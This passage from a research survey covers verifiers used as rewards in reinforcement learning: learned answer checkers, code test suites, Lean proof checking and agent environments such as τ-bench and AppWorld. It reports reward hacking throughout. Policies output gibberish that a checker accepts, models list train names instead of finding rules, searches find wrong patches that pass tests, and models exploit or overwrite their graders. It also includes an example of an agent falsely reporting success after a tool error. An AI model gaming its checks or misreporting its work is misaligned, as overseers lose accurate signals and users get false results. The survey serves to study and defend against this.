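TinyV, a reviewer that needs less compute, is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned on 159,000 examples to output only "True" or "False". They used it to recheck answers that Prime Verifier had rejected. This increased training compute by 6% and raised the average score over four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 57.2% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

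Most of that gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a benchmark of 250 hard-to-check answers that Xu and colleagues built themselves and graded with a language model. TinyV added 10.0 points for the first model and 6.4 for the second on that benchmark, but an average of only 0.2 and 1.6 points on the other three. The training problems also favoured TinyV, because Xu and colleagues chose ones on which the rule had rejected correct answers.

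Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's own false-positive rate is unreported. This is a serious gap because that rate largely determines how often the hybrid rewards wrong answers. Cai and colleagues instead send TinyV a sample of the rule's rejections to estimate the rule's false-negative rate, then correct the training update for it. A later section covers such corrections.

### Fine-tuned checkers as rewards

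To test whether a more accurate reviewer would help more than an untrained one, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 examples of its own reasoning that had reached the same verdict as GPT-4o. The model is a generative checker, meaning that it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. On answers that Math-Verify had rejected, fine-tuning raised its average recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%.

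The researchers then used it in the hybrid to train Qwen2.5-7B. At regular intervals, they had GPT-4o judge responses to 1,000 training problems to see whether rising rewards meant better answers. After about 450 steps, the training reward jumped while GPT-4o's ratings of the responses fell steadily. The policy had learned to output a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long stretch of gibberish, because the checker accepted both. Even the best checkpoint from this run scored 55.6%, barely above the 55.0% from the rule alone.

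The same checker did more harm on other training data. On Skywork-OR1, the policy reached 55.5%, compared with 58.7% when trained with the rule. On general science data, it scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, down from 36.4% before training. Training with the rule raised the score to 41.4%.

Huang and colleagues then tested several checkers against 13 kinds of fake answer. Prefixes asserting that the answer is correct fooled the fine-tuned checker 35.0% of the time, up from 21.7% before fine-tuning. But vulnerability to such attacks did not always lead to reward hacking. The original checker accepted 23.6% of near-empty answers, yet the policy trained against it never exploited this. Another fine-tuned generative checker, general-verifier, also accepted many of the fake answers, but the policy trained against it averaged 57.0% and showed no sign of hacking.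 Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies were too weak to find some of the checkers' flaws, so a stronger policy might exploit a checker that looked safe in these runs.

Checkers that give a verdict without writing out reasoning were harder to fool. One example is xVerify, a family of models that Chen and colleagues trained to match answers. In the attacks that Huang and colleagues report in detail, its 3-billion-parameter version accepted at most 1.1% of fake answers of any one type. When they used it in a hybrid reward, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's verdicts. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives an attacker more text to steer. xVerify and the generative checkers also learned from different examples, which could also explain the result.

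Chen and colleagues designed xVerify for evaluation. On their test set, the 3-billion-parameter version judged 96.2% of mathematics responses correctly, against 86.7% for Math-Verify. The gap over all question types is wider, 97.3% against 65.9%, but this includes multiple-choice and classification questions, which Math-Verify is not built for. When the two were used as rewards, however, Gupta and Joshi reported that xVerify improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points.

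One likely reason is that a policy adapts to its checker. Gupta and Joshi note that policies learn to put their answers in a box to satisfy Math-Verify, which removes some false negatives without changing the checker. A fixed test set cannot show this adaptation, because its responses come from models that never trained against the checker. Chen and colleagues also added many unusual answer formats that a policy may seldom write to their test set. Offline accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much a checker will improve training, and it does not measure how easily a policy can fool the checker.

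### Wrong reference answers

All of these methods assume that the stored answer is right. Xu and colleagues found three problems whose reference answers were wrong while reviewing rejections, but they weren't looking for such errors, so this is weak evidence of how common they are. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Zhu and Kang that tried to build a set of wrong labels from a model's answers that had been marked incorrect. Of those answers, 16.4% were actually correct, because the reference was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed. In a sample of problems that ask for a database query, 62% had annotation errors.

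An incomplete reference causes a milder version of the same problem. If an equation has two solutions and the dataset stores only one, a policy that finds the other gets a 0, and better normalisation will not help.

A language model does not catch wrong references either if it only compares the response with the reference. Huang and colleagues told GPT-4o that it did not need to answer the question, so their precision of 99% measures agreement with the reference, whether or not the reference is right.

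Finding such errors requires solving the problem again or going back to its source, as He and colleagues did in part for DeepMath-103K. Rechecking the labels was the only remedy Gupta and Joshi reviewed that worked against wrong references.

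## Running tests and checking formal proofs

A checker judges a program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. Each input and its expected output form a test, and the tests for one task form its test suite. The checker cannot judge the program by comparing its text with a reference, because two correct programs may share almost no lines.

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the sum of all primes below *n*. The suite has three tests: 10 should give 17, 20 should give 77 and 25 should give 100. A policy submits this:

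```python
def sum_primes(n):
    total = 0
    for k in range(2, n):
        if k in (2, 3) or (k % 2 != 0 and k % 3 != 0):
            total += k
    return total
```

The function adds 2, 3 and every larger number not divisible by 2 or 3. Up to 24, those numbers are exactly the primes, so the function passes all three tests. But it also counts 25 as a prime, so it fails a fourth test with *n* = 30, returning 154 instead of 129.

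A test suite checks only a sample of a program's behaviour, so a wrong program can pass. Tests therefore tend to err by accepting wrong programs, whereas rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. A suite rejects a correct program only when something other than incomplete coverage is at fault, such as an incorrect expected output or a requirement that the task never mentioned.

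More tests help only if they include inputs on which the code fails. A hundred extra tests with *n* at 25 or below would have missed this bug.

### HumanEval with 80 times as many tests

HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python tasks, originally had an average of 9.6 tests per task. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) raised the average to 764.1 with a tool called EvalPlus, described in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* ChatGPT first wrote about 30 inputs for each task. EvalPlus then made small random changes to them, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list, to produce about 1,000 more. It ran the reference solution and the tested model's program on the same inputs and treated any difference in output as a failure.

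With the extra tests, almost every score fell across the 26 language models in the study. GPT-4 dropped from 88.4% to 76.2%. One of ChatGPT's programs was meant to return the elements common to two lists in sorted order, but it converted the sorted elements to a set, which does not preserve order. None of the original tests exposed the mistake. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests scored higher than it on the expanded set.

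A few well-chosen tests caught nearly as many wrong programs as the full suite. Liu and colleagues built a smaller suite of about 14 tests per task by adding tests that had caught other models' wrong programs. GPT-4 scored 78.7% on it, close to its score on the full suite. It scored 86.0% on another suite of about 11 tests per task, chosen to run the same branches of the code as the full suite. Covering the same branches is evidently a much weaker check than using inputs known to expose errors.

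EvalPlus depends on the reference solution for its expected outputs. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 (11%) of HumanEval's reference solutions. One solution, which checked whether a date was valid, rejected 31 December 1999 because it was missing a pair of brackets. The researchers rewrote and tested all the reference solutions for their extended benchmark.

### Repository tests that reject correct patches

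Tests for a whole code repository raise a further problem, because their authors usually wrote them for one particular change. SWE-bench takes its tasks from bug reports that the developers of open-source Python projects have already resolved. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and it has to write a patch. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests that decide the result. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. The other set passes both before and after the fix, to catch patches that break something else. The model sees neither set, and its patch must pass both. (The next section deals with the actions an agent takes on the way to a patch.)

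SWE-bench Verified contains 500 such tasks that software engineers had already screened for unfair tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the task description never mentioned.

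One test file, for example, imports a function by a name that appears nowhere in the bug report. A patch that fixes the bug without a function of that name fails before any test runs. In another task, the original developers fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three even though the description mentions only one.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. The audit also could not measure how often the tests accept wrong patches, because it selected tasks based on the model's failures.

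Overly strict tests can also reward a model for remembering the original fix, and may fail a model that works out its own correct fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the fact that the project had added this parameter in a later release.

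OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it as well. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. Agents that could run the code examined these, and a researcher made the final decision, which was that 200 were broken. A separate review, in which five engineers examined each task, found 249 broken.

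The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. Both figures are probably too low, since a reviewer notices a weak test only after thinking of a wrong patch that would pass it.

### Searching for wrong patches that pass

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) tested 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks by asking a language model for patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. The model received the bug report, the tests that the fix should pass and the first 30 lines of the real fix, labelled as the solution to avoid. It could propose up to three patches per task.

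Rajan compared the text of each patch that passed with the real fix, then ran both on 6 to 12 further inputs. The task counted as accepting a wrong patch only if the patch and the fix behaved differently on at least one of those inputs. A stricter count included only differences on inputs that the bug report describes.

| Searching model | Tasks that accept a patch with different behaviour | Tasks where the difference appears on an input from the report |
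|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the real fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs. The tests were the same throughout, so the rate depends on the searcher as much as on the test suite. The setup in the bottom row is closest to reward training, where the policy does not see the fix either. The stricter column is safer to quote, because a patch can differ from the original fix and still be valid. All 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

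Gupta and Joshi's survey quotes a rate of 28.5% from the first version of Rajan's paper, which had not compared the passing patches with the real fix. That comparison later showed that 3 of the 14 tasks counted as faulty had accepted only the correct solution, which lowered the rate to 11 of 49, or 22.4%. When Sonnet 5.5 wrote "wrong" patches without seeing the real fix, 31% of those that passed were the real fix.

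Models that are trying to solve the task submit wrong patches much less often. Rajan ran the same comparison on 873 attempts from the data used to fine-tune the coding agent SWE-agent-LM-32B. The developers had kept each attempt because its patch passed the tests. On a case from the bug report, 19.4% of the patches behaved differently from the real fix, and a language model reviewing those differences judged 6.9% of all the patches wrong. The corresponding rates in two other public training sets were 5.4% and 2.3%. No person checked these verdicts, and the probes may have missed some errors.

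Reward training falls between these two situations. Nobody tells the policy to look for wrong patches, but training reinforces any it finds.

When a language model wrote extra tests to catch incorrect patches, most of them rejected the real fix, as an earlier section noted. Rajan's repair procedure ran each new test on the real fix and discarded any that failed. A second model then judged whether the remaining tests would catch the incorrect patch. Without the check against the real fix, the second model rated seven of eight faulty tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. With the check, it rated five as repaired and running the tests confirmed two, though a file error caused most of these tests to target patches other than the intended ones.

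Running a new test is more reliable than using a judge. The test must pass on the real fix and fail on the wrong one. Rajan obtained such tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-agent-LM training data.

### Training against leaky tests

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) ran a preregistered experiment to test how weak tests affect a policy during training, which Rajan's audit does not measure. The experiment used MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. The EvalPlus project has generated roughly 105 more tests per task. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO on 250 tasks for 400 steps. Five runs used the original tests to compute the reward and five used the extra ones, with everything else the same.

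Reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests. On new tasks, which Zhang scored with the extra tests, the policies trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower than the others (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). Both groups had improved by 2 to 3 points on new MBPP tasks. The higher reward therefore mostly reflected easier tests, and a developer watching the reward curve would have overestimated the model's ability.

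Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found genuine bugs in 47.6%. Most of the rest failed for other reasons, including extra tests that rejected correct code, invalid inputs and time limits. Counting every one of these programs as wrong would therefore have given about twice as many wrong programs as Zhang found.

The share of false positives among rewarded programs stayed flat during training, and the untrained model already produced many of the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that training with the weak tests left existing errors uncorrected but did not introduce new ones.

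False positives could still misdirect individual updates. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so all of the positive advantage went to programs that the extra tests rejected. When a group contained both correct programs and false positives, both received the same reward, so GRPO could not favour the correct ones.

A check that required little compute predicted, before training, which tasks would produce the most errors. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. The rank correlation between this share and the false positives during training was 0.80. On the 77 tasks that the check flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. A developer could use this check to decide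 which tasks need better tests.

The small gap on new tasks is good evidence only for small models and short runs. Two other models of similar size also showed little average harm. But the experiment could not reliably detect a loss of less than 1.5 points, and a larger model or a longer run might learn to exploit errors that these models did not.

### Testing a stand-in for the real goal

Sometimes a checker runs exactly as its designer intended but tests only a proxy for the goal. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied logic puzzles that describe several trains and label each one eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

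The checker applies the submitted rule to the trains in the puzzle and tests whether it labels them correctly. It does not compare the rule with a stored answer, because the same rule can be written in many ways. But a model can pass this check without finding a rule, by listing the eastbound trains by name.

Models from the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, all trained with RLVR, submitted such lists. Gupta and Joshi report a rate of up to 74% for one model on hard puzzles. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which Helff and colleagues classify as models without RLVR, never did. Across all models, lists appeared 40 times in the ten easier levels and 458 times in the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini produced none at its low reasoning setting and 84 at its high setting. In some answers, the list was disguised as a rule.

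These models differ in many ways besides RLVR, so the comparison does not establish the cause. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of the same base model and changed only the checker. The redesigned checker renames all the trains and cars before it applies the submitted rule. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list that names "train0" does not.

Gupta and Joshi report that when the original checker supplied the reward, the policy's reward began to diverge from its score under the redesigned checker at about step 250, and the gap reached 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. When the redesigned checker supplied the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

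Renaming stops only shortcuts that depend on names. The colours and lengths of the cars stay the same, so an answer that fully described each eastbound train could still pass. Testing the rule on trains outside the puzzle would catch many such answers. The experiment also covers only one kind of puzzle.

Unlike Zhang's policies, this one learned to exploit its checker. One plausible reason is that listing labels works on every puzzle, whereas a wrong program that passes one MBPP task usually fails the next. A later section discusses which errors a policy can exploit in general.

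### What Lean certifies

A formal proof of a theorem about every whole number covers all of them, whereas tests check only a few inputs. The kernel of the proof assistant Lean, its core program, checks that each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic.

An accepted proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not mean what its author intended. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Someone who wants to state that *a* − *b* + *b* = *a* for all integers might declare *a* and *b* as natural numbers. The statement is then false, because for *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 the left side is 0 + 3 = 3. No valid proof exists, so every rollout receives a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem under GRPO.

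The same rule can make a false claim provable. For ordinary numbers, *n* − (*n* + 1) is always −1, but for Lean's natural numbers it is always 0. A policy could therefore earn a reward for proving a result that nobody meant to state.

### Faulty statements in formal benchmarks

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such errors in five widely used Lean benchmarks. They wrote programs that inspect statements for common mistakes and ran them on 13 versions of the benchmarks, with about 10,000 problems in total. The programs reported 4,833 possible faults and mechanically proved a defect in 398 of these cases, for example by finding a counterexample to the theorem or a contradiction among its conditions.

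The other findings are warnings, and many may be harmless. A typical one is about a division where the statement does not rule out a zero denominator (Lean defines division by zero as zero). Several of the 13 versions also contain the same problems, so neither count gives an error rate.

Contradictory conditions in a theorem are especially dangerous for training, because any conclusion follows from them. An early version of one problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, defined the smallest period of a sequence by requiring that no smaller number be a period. But zero always counts as a period, so no positive number could satisfy the condition, and a model could prove the theorem from this contradiction without doing any combinatorics.

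Other statements leave out part of the problem. One problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, but its Lean version contains only the inequality. Sometimes the original problem is wrong. A problem in ProverBench gives the solution of an equation with two variables swapped, and a perfect translation would preserve that mistake.

Even experts can find it hard to judge whether a difference between an exercise and its Lean version matters. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite an exercise on linear maps whose Lean version omits a condition they describe as necessary, that the space is finite-dimensional. But the result also holds for infinite-dimensional spaces under the axiom of choice, which Lean's mathematical library uses, so the Lean version is more general than the exercise but still true.

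When the researchers tested provers on corrected problems, they found that faulty statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Contradictory or incomplete statements are too easy to prove, and false ones can't be proved. Automatic translation raises the same concern on a larger scale. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them, and only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct.

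The software around the kernel can also fail. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug let one proof command report success even though the kernel had not checked the theorem in the usual way. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, relied on this bug. A checker can also accept a worthless proof if the file contains an axiom that assumes the result. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using a patched version of Lean, checking the axioms behind each proof and choosing the strictest available settings when the verdict serves as a reward.

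## Checking the result in an environment

A checker can run a program or verify a proof, but an agent (a language model that acts through software tools) often leaves no finished text to check. The checker then has to examine the state of the agent's environment, such as the contents of a shop's database.

### One episode

An episode is one complete attempt by an agent, the counterpart of a rollout on a mathematics problem. It begins with a goal and an initial state. The agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation, which the agent uses to choose its next action. When the episode ends, the checker tests whether the final state meets a success condition.

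*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of such tasks, with 115 in an online shop and 50 at an airline. In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, and she prefers whichever saves her more money. Returning the bottle saves $54.04 and the exchanges save $41.64, so the agent should return the bottle and tell her both amounts.

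| Part of the episode | In this task |
|---|---|
| Initial state | The shop's database, where the order's status is "delivered" |
| Goal | The customer's request, within the shop's policy |
| Actions | Messages to the customer, and calls to tools that read or change the database |
| Observations | The customer's replies and the tools' results, including errors |
| Final state | The database when the conversation ends |
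| Success condition | The database matches the one correct outcome, and the agent's messages contain 54.04 and 41.64 |

Suppose the agent makes the right choice and calls the return tool, but enters a payment ID that is not in the customer's profile. The tool returns "Error: payment not found" and changes nothing. The agent then tells the customer that it has arranged the return, that she will get $54.04 back and that the exchanges would have saved her $41.64. She thanks it and the conversation ends.

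Anyone who read only the messages would count this as a success. But the order's status is still "delivered" when it should be "return requested". The reward in τ-bench is the product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and the second is 1 if the messages contain the required information. Here the first is 0 and the second is 1, so the reward is 0.

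### How three environments decide success

An exact comparison of databases works only if the task has one correct outcome. If the instructions did not specify a payment method, for example, the simulated customer might name a different one on each run, and a correct agent would then leave a different database. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each shop task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent, examined every task with a low success rate and rewrote ambiguous instructions. The agent can still word its messages freely and look up any information, because neither changes the database.

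AppWorld, which Trivedi and colleagues released in 2024, runs tests on the final state instead of comparing it with a complete expected database. Agents write code to operate nine simulated everyday apps, such as shopping, email and payments. According to *ProST* (2025), a task takes about ten calls to these apps on average, and people wrote the assertions that the final database must satisfy. The tests check for unintended changes as well as completion (*When Interfaces Speak*, 2026), so an agent that pays the right person but also deletes an unrelated email could fail. The tests can accept several correct end states, but they only catch the side effects that someone thought to test for.

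The same tests can produce different scores in training and evaluation. In the AppWorld experiments of *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the training reward is the fraction of tests that pass, while success in evaluation requires passing all of them. An agent that passes four of five tests gets 0.8 in training and 0 in evaluation. Fractional rewards help when no attempt in a GRPO group fully succeeds, because the attempts can still get different rewards. However, an agent can also complete the task, cause some damage and lose only a little reward.

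In SWE-Gym, the final state is a code repository that the agent has edited, and the agent succeeds if the repository's tests pass. An earlier section covered the defects of such tests. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, collected 64,689 tasks from 358 Python projects but built working environments for only 11 projects, which left 2,438 usable tasks. Configuring and validating these took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 hours of processor time. The saved environments, one per task, take up 6 terabytes.

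### Rebuilding the state from the tool log

Comparing final states shows that the water-bottle episode failed, but not which action went wrong. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, use state replay to recover more of the episode. Their agents help a simulated customer fill a shopping cart from a catalogue of 10,000 products. Afterwards, the checker starts with an empty cart and reapplies the results of the successful tool calls in order to reconstruct the cart's contents after each change. A call that returned an error changes nothing in the replay, whatever the agent told the customer.

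The checker compares the rebuilt cart with a hidden target cart. Suppose the customer wants a kettle and two mugs, and the agent adds these and a teapot. Recall, the share of wanted items that are in the cart, is 3/3. Precision, the share of items in the cart that the customer wanted, is 3/4. If the agent had instead added only the kettle and one mug, recall would be 2/3 and precision 1. Both carts fail an exact comparison, but the agents need different corrections.

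This distinction mattered for Qwen3.5-35B, one of the eight agents in the study. It had the highest recall, 0.85, but its precision, 0.89, was lower than that of five other agents. It was good at finding the products the customer wanted, but it too often added ones the customer didn't want. It also made 44 tool calls per conversation, while most agents made about 25.

The checker uses a language-model judge only for what the record cannot settle. A model first extracts the factual claims from each of the agent's replies. The checker then compares claims about actions with the tool log, and claims about prices, stock and totals with the catalogue and the rebuilt cart. The judge decides whether the catalogue supports other claims about a product, such as its material, and rates qualities of the conversation, such as whether a reply helped the customer. The rate of claimed actions with no matching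 tool call ranged from 5.0% to 15.8% across the eight agents, so false reports of success like the one to Mei Davis are a realistic concern.

Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde also list ten questions that a developer might ask about an episode, and identify the evidence needed to answer each one. A developer can answer two of them by comparing the final cart with the target: whether the cart is right and, if not, whether an item is missing or extra. With only the messages and tool log, the developer can answer one, whether the agent carried out an action it claimed. Adding the target cart, the catalogue and the reason the episode ended to the messages and log raises the total to seven.

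To answer the other three questions, a checker needs records from the simulated customer, such as when it first mentioned each item. Without these records, the checker could mark a search in turn 2 as wrong for missing a product that the customer first requested in turn 9.

### What a cleaned transcript leaves out

In a better attempt at the water-bottle task, the agent might respond to the payment error by looking up the customer's profile, finding the right credit card and repeating the call, which succeeds. A developer turning this attempt into training data might delete the failed call and the error message to make a tidier example for imitation. The remaining transcript shows a correct return, but a model trained on it gets no example of how to respond to the error.

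The failed attempt is useful too. The two attempts are identical up to the error, after which one agent looks up the profile and the other claims success. Comparing them shows which action decided the result. For the replayable episodes that they recommend, Li and colleagues list ten fields, shown here with examples from the attempt that recovered:

| Field | What to release | In the water-bottle task |
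|---|---|---|
| Task state | Starting files or database, and the environment's version | The shop's database before the conversation |
| Goal and constraints | The request, any hidden tests and the policy | The customer's instructions and the limit of one return or exchange |
| Action schema | Available tools, their arguments, time limits and permissions | The return tool and the three arguments it takes |
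| Observations | Tool outputs, logs, screenshots and errors | "Error: payment not found" |
| State differences | What each action changed | Nothing after the first call, "return requested" after the second |
| Failures and retries | Failed calls, rejected changes and recoveries | The wrong payment ID and the corrected call |
| Success condition | The tests, grader or required final state | The expected database and the two amounts |
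| Scaffold | The prompt, memory, tool wrapper and stopping rule around the model | The agent's instructions and the signal that ends the conversation |
| Budget and sampling | Number of attempts, token and time limits, temperature | How many times the agent tried this task |
| Lineage and split | The generating model, checker version, filters and data split | Which model acted as the agent, and whether this is a test task |

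The record should include the scaffold because a new stopping rule or tool wrapper can raise an agent's score without any change to the model. It should also include the state differences because a later reader may want to apply a success condition the original developer did not think of.

Keeping the intermediate record does not guarantee that training will use it. *ProCredit* (2026) argues that an outcome reward reduces a long attempt to one number and discards how much progress the agent made and when. It presents a method that gives credit for progress and reports the highest completion rates on AppWorld at three model sizes. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), also based on AppWorld, argues that outcome rewards alone can be enough for long tasks. Researchers disagree about how much of the intermediate record a policy needs during training, though the record is plainly useful for diagnosis.

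### Training on successes and failures

SWE-Gym offers some evidence that fine-tuning on successful episodes can improve a coding model. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 491 successful episodes from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its score rose from 7.0% to 20.6% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 3.0% to 15.3% on SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300 tasks.

Pan and colleagues then had the fine-tuned model attempt the training tasks, which produced another 868 successful episodes. They retrained the original model on the earlier episodes and the new ones together. The score on SWE-bench Lite fell to 8.7%, even though every added episode had passed its tests, so passing the check was evidently not enough to make an episode good training material. They suggest that a stronger starting model or a more advanced reward method might have done better.

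A second experiment used a more constrained agent that follows a fixed workflow. Two rounds of training on its own successes raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 7.0% to 10.0%, while a 32-billion-parameter model improved only from 19.0% to 19.7%. To stop easy tasks from dominating the training data, the researchers kept at most two successes per task, preferring those with the fewest turns. This probably removed many episodes in which the agent made a mistake and recovered.

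Pan and colleagues trained a separate model on 1,318 successful episodes and 1,318 failed ones to predict whether an episode succeeded. They then used it to choose among several attempts at each task. With 16 attempts per task, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.6% to 32.0%. At least one attempt was correct on 42.8% of tasks, so the model often chose a wrong attempt when a right one was available.

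This is weak evidence on whether training on failures improves the agent itself, because no run in the study trained the policy on them. In the mathematics experiments of Xiong and colleagues, learning from rejected rollouts added little to a refined version of filtering. An agent's failures may be more informative because they include error messages and changes of state. A direct test would train two copies of one policy on the same tasks with the same amount of compute, one on successful episodes only and the other on both successes and failures.

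### Missed side effects and unstable environments

An agent can reach the correct final state even if it broke a rule along the way. The shop's policy in τ-bench requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before a return, but an agent that skips this step leaves the database in the same state as one that follows it. Yao and colleagues therefore acknowledge that a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success. In the shopping study, GPT-OSS 20B made 15.3% of its additions to the cart before the customer had confirmed them, which could not be detected from the final cart. To catch such violations, the checker has to examine the order of events as well as the final state.

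The environment can also change between runs. If a new library version breaks a repository's tests, a correct patch fails. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues save a complete software environment for every task.

*Explore More, Drift Less* points out that longer episodes have more ways to end in a fault or a cut-off instead of a verdict. If the training code records a server crash as a 0, the update penalises everything the agent did before the crash. To reduce the problem, the paper uses a stabilised AppWorld server and a moderate limit on turns during training, which it raises for testing. Gupta and Joshi report that penalising cut-off responses adds noise to the reward. Leaving them out of the update helped when the length limit was short, but not when it was long.

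Simulated customers vary even when the database does not. In τ-bench, the same action on the same database always has the same effect, but a language model writes the customer's replies and can phrase them differently each time. Yao and colleagues therefore measure how often an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at a task. If it succeeds in $c$ of $n$ attempts, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

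If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts at a task, for example, the estimated chance that two attempts both succeed is 15/28, or 54%. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but succeeded in all eight attempts only about 25% of the time. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, the second figure would be about 2%. The agent must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others, which the single-attempt average does not show.

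An agent's score also depends on the simulated customer. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde cite a study by Seshadri and colleagues in which changing the customer model shifted a GPT-4o agent's success on the τ-bench shop tasks by nearly nine points. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde's own simulated customer has access to the target cart and sometimes reveals a product's exact name after the agent has failed to find it, so the agent can succeed despite a poor search. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which the customer can also use tools in one set of tasks. The final state in those tasks depends on both parties, so an agent could lose its reward because of the customer's mistake.

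### Graders within the agent's reach

An agent that can run commands and edit files may be able to access the program that grades it, or files that the grader uses. It could then earn a reward without doing the task. Gupta and Joshi treat such access as a separate source of error, because even an accurate grader is useless if the agent can alter it.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek exploited weaknesses in their evaluation during multi-step tasks. On standard tasks, the rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On harder versions with the same opportunities to exploit the evaluation, it ranged from 1.2% to 22.3%, so a low rate on standard tasks is weak evidence of a low rate on harder ones. Gupta and Joshi's range of 0% to 22.3% combines the two sets.

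DeepSeek-V3 shares a base model with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but its post-training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Its exploit rate on the standard tasks was only 0.6%. This is consistent with the idea that reward training encourages exploits, but the two models' post-training also differed in other ways.

Thaman also tested a hardened environment, which gave the agent access to fewer files and separated it more strictly from the grader. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the restrictions did not noticeably hinder honest work. The tests cover only exploits that current models attempt, and Thaman expects more capable models to find subtler ones.

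Reading the models' reasoning would be a weaker defence, because 28% of the exploits by models that show their reasoning came without an explicit rationale. A correct result doesn't rule out an exploit either, since Thaman scored correctness and exploits separately and some runs counted as both.

These rates come from evaluation, but reward training reinforces any exploit that works. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Wu in which a small model could overwrite its own evaluator during training. The model's exploit rate reached 99.9%, and it solved only 1.2% of the problems.

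### Documents and spreadsheets

No program can test every requirement for some agent outputs, such as financial models and presentations, so developers often have a judge apply a rubric. (A later section covers rubric scoring and judges' errors.) The judge still needs evidence that shows whether each criterion is met. For example, if a criterion requires a spreadsheet's total to update when its inputs change, the judge needs the file itself, because text extracted from it looks the same whether the total is a formula or a number the agent typed in.

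Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, tested how much the evidence matters. Two bankers judged the files from one episode of each of 24 investment-banking tasks against 2,464 criteria. They agreed on 92.1% of the criteria, and a senior reviewer settled the final labels. The researchers then compared these labels with the verdicts of four automatic checkers, including their own, Gandalf. They repeated the comparison on 24 personal-assistant tasks, in which agents send messages and manage calendars.

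| Checker | Main evidence | Wrong verdicts, banking | Wrong verdicts, personal assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Original files and tools in the agent's environment | 9.2% | 5.3% |
| Archipelago | Changes to files, and text extracted from them | 10.3% | 21.8% |
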